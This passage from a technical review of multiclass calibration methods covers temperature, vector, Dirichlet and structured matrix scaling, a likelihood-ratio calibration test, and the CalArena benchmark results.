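| Temperature | T = 2 | (0.52, 0.28, 0.20) | 1 | 1 |
| Vector | b₃ = log 2 | (0.64, 0.18, 0.18) | 20 | 2,000 |
| Matrix | W₁₃ = 0.25 | (0.57, 0.29, 0.14) | 110 | 1,001,000 |

Temperature scaling corrects general overconfidence or underconfidence. It never changes the order of the classes. It also treats them all alike, so it can't correct f if f overestimates one class and underestimates another. *Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem in a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. After temperature scaling, a test of top-class calibration gave a p-value of 0.017, but a classwise test gave one below 0.0001, because the probabilities of two classes were off in opposite directions. In a simulated three-class problem, Silva Filho and colleagues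 found that temperature scaling improved calibration for two classes where their probabilities lay between 0.1 and 0.4, but worsened it elsewhere.

Vector scaling can raise or lower individual classes. Suppose f was calibrated, and class 3 then became twice as common relative to the other two, while the distribution of inputs within each class stayed the same. The setting in the table is the exact correction for this change. But vector scaling adjusts each class's score using only that class's probability. With four classes, it gives the predictions (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2) the same corrected ratio of class 1 to class 2. If f mistakes class 2 for class 1 mainly when class 3 is also plausible, the ratio should be lower for the first prediction, which matrix scaling can learn.

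Even matrix scaling does not change the classifier with the six orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) assume that the inputs in each class follow a normal distribution and that f is a logistic classifier. They show that r then has exactly the form of matrix scaling if all classes have the same covariance. If the covariances differ, r also contains squares and products of the logarithms, which takes K³ + K² + K parameters, or 1,110 for ten classes. Berta and colleagues fitted this quadratic version only for two classes, where it has three parameters.

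### Dirichlet calibration and its penalty

Kull and colleagues reach the same formula from an assumption about the predictions. Suppose the predictions that f gives to examples of class j follow a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to the product of pₖ^(αⱼₖ − 1) over all classes k. By Bayes' rule, the true frequency of class j at p is proportional to this density times the overall frequency of class j. The logarithm of that product is

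Σₖ (αⱼₖ − 1)zₖ + a constant for class j,

which is a matrix scaling score. Kull and colleagues call the method Dirichlet calibration. It uses one Dirichlet density per class, unlike the kernel estimate of r, which uses one per calibration example. The assumption only motivates the formula, and the method can work well without it.

Guo and colleagues had found that matrix scaling performed very poorly, and they concluded that any map with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit a small calibration set, even with regularisation. Regularisation means adding a penalty to the loss that keeps the parameters small. Kull and colleagues agreed only in part, and proposed the penalty

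λ · (average of Wⱼₖ² over j ≠ k) + μ · (average of bⱼ²).

The diagonal entries of W, which scale each class by its own probability, are not penalized. Cross-validation on the calibration set determines λ and μ.

With this penalty, matrix scaling had the best average rank for log loss among five methods on 14 neural networks. Kull and colleagues then set all the matrix's off-diagonal entries to zero. This made almost no difference for six networks but clearly worsened the log loss for the other eight, so those entries had captured real interactions between classes. The gains over simpler methods were often small. For a DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-100, the log loss was 2.017 before recalibration, 1.057 after temperature scaling and 1.051 after penalised matrix scaling, which has 10,100 parameters.

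### Structured matrix scaling

Berta and colleagues keep the formula of matrix scaling but change the penalty. They apply temperature scaling first, which brings confident and less confident classifiers to a common scale. They then write W as the identity matrix plus a diagonal correction v and an off-diagonal correction M, and minimise

average log loss + (K/n)(‖b‖² + ‖v‖²) + (K(K−1)/n)‖M‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. With a strong penalty, all the corrections are close to zero and the result is temperature scaling. With enough data, the map can approach full matrix scaling. Leaving out M gives a smaller version, structured vector scaling.

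In their penalties for K classes, Kull and colleagues divide the sum of squared off-diagonal entries by K(K−1), while Berta and colleagues multiply it by K(K−1). With 100 classes and 5,000 calibration examples, each squared off-diagonal entry has a weight of about 2 in structured matrix scaling and about one ten-millionth in Dirichlet calibration with the default λ of 0.001. With three classes and the same number of examples, the two weights differ only by a factor of about seven.

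The structured penalty is also equivalent to a prior on M in which each off-diagonal entry comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/(2K(K−1)). The standard deviation is 0.29 for three classes and 0.007 for 100. The expected sum of squares of these entries is 1/2 for any K, so adding classes spreads the same total freedom over more entries.

Berta and colleagues searched for better weights and exponents on 33 tabular datasets. They kept the simple formula above because, on 32 other datasets, the tuned values did no better than setting every weight and exponent to 1.

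They then compared the methods on the networks that Kull and colleagues had used and on two more for ImageNet. The table shows how much each method changed the log loss on test images. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Data and network | Temperature | Vector | Structured vector | Matrix | Dirichlet | Structured matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | −0.149 | −0.150 | −0.151 | −0.146 | −0.149 | −0.155 |
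| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | −0.023 | −0.076 | −0.073 | −0.077 | −0.076 | −0.080 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 | −0.961 | −0.958 | −0.967 | +28.98 | +1.075 | −0.970 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 | −0.134 | −0.266 | −0.219 | +8.20 | +0.166 | −0.273 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | −0.047 | −0.015 | −0.049 | not run | not run | not run |

These results show a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains because the formula can't match r, and variance is the error from fitting noise in the calibration labels. By a standard approximation, each parameter fitted without a penalty raises the expected log loss on new examples by about 1/(2n). The calibration sets for the CIFAR networks had 5,000 images, so the 110 parameters that matrix scaling uses for ten classes add about 0.011 to this loss.

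For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, this penalty slightly outweighs the benefit of the extra parameters. Plain matrix scaling is 0.003 worse than temperature scaling, while the structured version is 0.006 better. LeNet-5 needs different corrections for different classes, so even plain matrix scaling gains 0.054 over temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, the 10,100 parameters outnumber the examples and the approximation breaks down. The map can then fit the calibration labels almost perfectly by returning extreme probabilities, which incur a very large loss when they are wrong on new images.

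The Dirichlet results for CIFAR-100 probably reflect the choice of λ and μ more than the method. For DenseNet-40, Kull and colleagues reported a log loss of 1.059 after Dirichlet calibration with tuned penalties, whereas the table implies about 3.09. In their tabular experiments, Berta and colleagues fixed λ and μ at 0.001 because even a single fit took about 70 times as long as structured matrix scaling. They presumably did the same here.

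### The linear log odds method and its test

Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026), in *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, combine a recalibration map with a test of calibration. Their multicategory linear log odds method compares each class with a baseline class, here class K:

log(gₖ / gK) = log δₖ + γₖ · log(pₖ / pK).

This map is a special case of matrix scaling and has 2(K−1) parameters. If every δ and γ equals 1, the map leaves all predictions unchanged. The choice of baseline class affects the result slightly.

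The likelihood ratio test checks whether the best-fitting parameters describe the labels much better than the value 1 does. Its statistic is 2n times the fall in average log loss on the n examples used to fit the parameters. If the classifier is calibrated and n is large, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with 2(K−1) degrees of freedom. With ten classes, this distribution has mean 18, and the test rejects calibration at the 5 per cent level if the statistic exceeds 28.9.

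Vennos and colleagues applied the method to a VGG network on CIFAR-10, with 8,000 images for fitting and 2,000 for testing. Recalibration reduced the statistic on the test images from 123 to 24.7 (p = 0.13). The ECE was 0.021 with the new method and 0.020 with both temperature scaling and vector scaling. But the test still rejected calibration after temperature scaling (p = 0.002), mainly because of the cat and dog classes. It did not reject calibration after vector scaling (p = 0.14).

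The test detects only miscalibration that some map in this family can correct, so the classifier with the six orderings would usually pass, however large n is.

Temperature and vector scaling can take the logarithms of a classifier's probabilities as input, as in the formulas above. They can therefore be applied to classifiers such as random forests, which don't produce the raw scores that neural networks turn into probabilities, although Vennos and colleagues consider them unusable for such classifiers. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues compared log-probabilities with raw scores as input on image classifiers, and log-probabilities never did significantly worse. On ImageNet, vector scaling did much better with log-probabilities.

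### How CalArena compares methods

Berta and colleagues published CalArena in May 2026 because earlier comparisons were small and sometimes contradicted each other. It has seven benchmarks and nearly 2,000 experiments. Each experiment consists of one model's stored predictions on one dataset, with separate calibration and test sets.

| Benchmark | Models | Datasets | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
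| TabRepo, two classes | 8 | 104 | 832 |
| TabArena, two classes | 11 | 30 | 314 |
| Vision, two classes | 9 | 3 | 13 |
| TabRepo, more classes | 8 | 65 | 520 |
| TabArena, more classes | 11 | 8 | 84 |
| Vision, more classes | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| ImageNet | 8 | 1 | 8 |

TabRepo contains predictions from classical models for tabular data, such as logistic regression and boosted trees. TabArena contains predictions from newer models, including networks pretrained on many tables. The multiclass vision benchmark covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and datasets of house numbers, birds, skin lesions and retinal scans.

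In each experiment, a method's win rate is the share of its competitors, including the uncorrected model, that it beats on test-set Brier score. Recalibration can lower the Brier score only by lowering the calibration error. Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score to log loss because a single zero probability can make log loss infinite.

CalArena reports ECE but doesn't rank methods by it, because binned estimates favour recalibration by binning and ignore lost refinement. In an extreme case on ImageNet, histogram binning with ten equal-size bins per class lowered top-class ECE by 2.8 percentage points, slightly more than vector scaling did, but also lowered accuracy by 74 percentage points. The highest bin for each class contains a tenth of the images, but only about a thousandth of all images belong to the class. The corrected probability is therefore about 0.01 at most, and roughly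 a hundred classes are nearly tied for each image. Most predictions are then wrong, but ECE is low because the top-class probabilities are low too. The Brier score, which also measures refinement, rose by 0.65.

### Results for two classes

With two classes, quadratic scaling, Platt scaling of the log odds (a straight-line fit) and beta calibration had the best win rates on average. Each is a formula with two or three parameters. A smooth spline curve came fourth. On TabRepo, even the best win rate was only about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for the uncorrected model, so there was little to gain. On the vision benchmark, the best method's win rate was above 0.8 and the uncorrected model's was below 0.2.

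### Results for more classes

Structured matrix scaling had the highest average win rate across the three smaller multiclass benchmarks. It won nearly 70% of its comparisons on TabRepo and nearly 95% on the vision benchmark, where the uncorrected model won less than 20%. Structured vector scaling and plain vector scaling came next. The following table shows the average improvement in Brier score, multiplied by 100. "One-versus-rest" methods correct each class separately and then normalise the probabilities.

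| Method | TabRepo | TabArena | Vision | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.63 | 0.02 | 5.17 | not run |
| Structured vector scaling | 0.52 | 0.02 | 4.80 | 0.33 |
| Vector scaling | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4.83 | 0.00 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.41 | −0.02 | 4.09 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.36 | −0.01 | 0.06 | not run |
| Matrix scaling | −0.04 | −0.06 | −10.12 | not run |
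| Splines, one-versus-rest | 0.52 | 0.03 | 4.39 | not run |
| Isotonic, one-versus-rest | 0.45 | −0.06 | 4.16 | −1.46 |
| Equal-size bins, one-versus-rest | −4.39 | −1.81 | −5.10 | −65.06 |
| Dirichlet kernel | −0.32 | −0.28 | 0.25 | not run |
| CatBoost | 0.65 | −0.14 | 3.62 | not run |

Plain matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration and structured matrix scaling all use the same formula with K(K+1) parameters. Only the structured version clearly beats temperature scaling. Berta and colleagues find that the other two barely improve on temperature scaling by win rate and are worse by average Brier score. The ranking depends on whether the penalty suits the number of classes and examples, not on the number of parameters, which is the same for all three.

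Splines support this reading. They can fit many different curves but are penalized for roughness, and they did about as well as structured vector scaling on TabRepo and had the best average score on TabArena. Boosted trees also support it. On the two-class TabRepo data, CatBoost did better when Berta and colleagues limited it to shallow trees or required the corrected probability to increase with the original one, and best when they did both.

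On TabRepo, histogram binning and the Dirichlet kernel had lower win rates than the uncorrected model. The kernel's bandwidth may partly explain its low win rate. Berta and colleagues set the bandwidth to n^(−2/(K+3)), the theoretical order without its unknown constant. With ten classes and 10,000 examples, the bandwidth is 0.24, which is wide enough to average over very different predictions.

One-versus-rest methods become less competitive as the number of classes grows. On the TabRepo datasets with three classes, splines beat structured matrix scaling more often than they lost to it. As Berta and colleagues added datasets with four, five and six classes, the win rate of structured matrix scaling rose well above one half. With three classes, fitting a separate curve to each class misses few interactions, and each class usually has plenty of positive examples.

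On TabArena, the largest average improvement in Brier score from any recalibration method was 0.0003, and most methods made the score slightly worse. These newer models may already be well calibrated, or they may have errors that none of the methods can learn to correct from the available data.

### ImageNet

With 1,000 classes, Berta and colleagues did not run the matrix methods, because fitting about a million parameters would have been too slow. The best method was ensemble temperature scaling, with a win rate of almost 1. It takes a weighted average of the temperature-scaled prediction, the original prediction and equal probabilities for all classes. Because the weights add up to one, it has only three free parameters, the temperature and two of the weights.

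It improved the Brier score by 0.0042, compared with 0.0032 for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling improved log loss more, by 0.040 compared with 0.026. Structured vector scaling has 2,000 parameters, but it performed almost the same as temperature scaling, which suggests that the penalty kept its class-specific corrections very small. Without a penalty, vector scaling left the Brier score unchanged and made log loss worse. Among the one-versus-rest methods, only Platt scaling improved on the original networks.

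Guo and colleagues' warning about maps with very many parameters has therefore not been fully tested. Structured matrix scaling works with the 10,100 parameters needed for CIFAR-100, but neither comparison shows how well it would work with a million parameters.

### Limits of the comparison

CalArena runs every method with fixed settings, which puts Dirichlet calibration at a disadvantage because its inventors recommend tuning λ and μ for each dataset. The same people developed structured matrix scaling and CalArena, and they had explored the method's settings on TabRepo. They settled on 1 for every weight and exponent, so overfitting to TabRepo is unlikely to explain the method's success there.

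The vision results come from only 20 experiments on six datasets. Berta and colleagues resample these experiments as if they were independent, although several networks share the same images, so the published intervals are probably too narrow. CalArena also omits several methods from the previous section. Recursive splitting and Brenier isotonic regression were too slow, and Berta and colleagues found no public code for Arad and Rosset's methods. The benchmark doesn't include language models, because next-token prediction has so many classes that only a few of the methods could run.

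A better Brier score also doesn't show that a classifier is fully calibrated, but differences between scores give a lower bound on the calibration error that remains after some methods. On the vision benchmark, structured matrix scaling improved the score by 0.0108 more than temperature scaling did. The average squared calibration error after temperature scaling must therefore have been at least about 0.01, which corresponds to an L2 error of about 0.1. The comparison gives no such bound for structured matrix scaling, because no other method had a better average score on that benchmark. Its remaining error could be close to zero or much larger.
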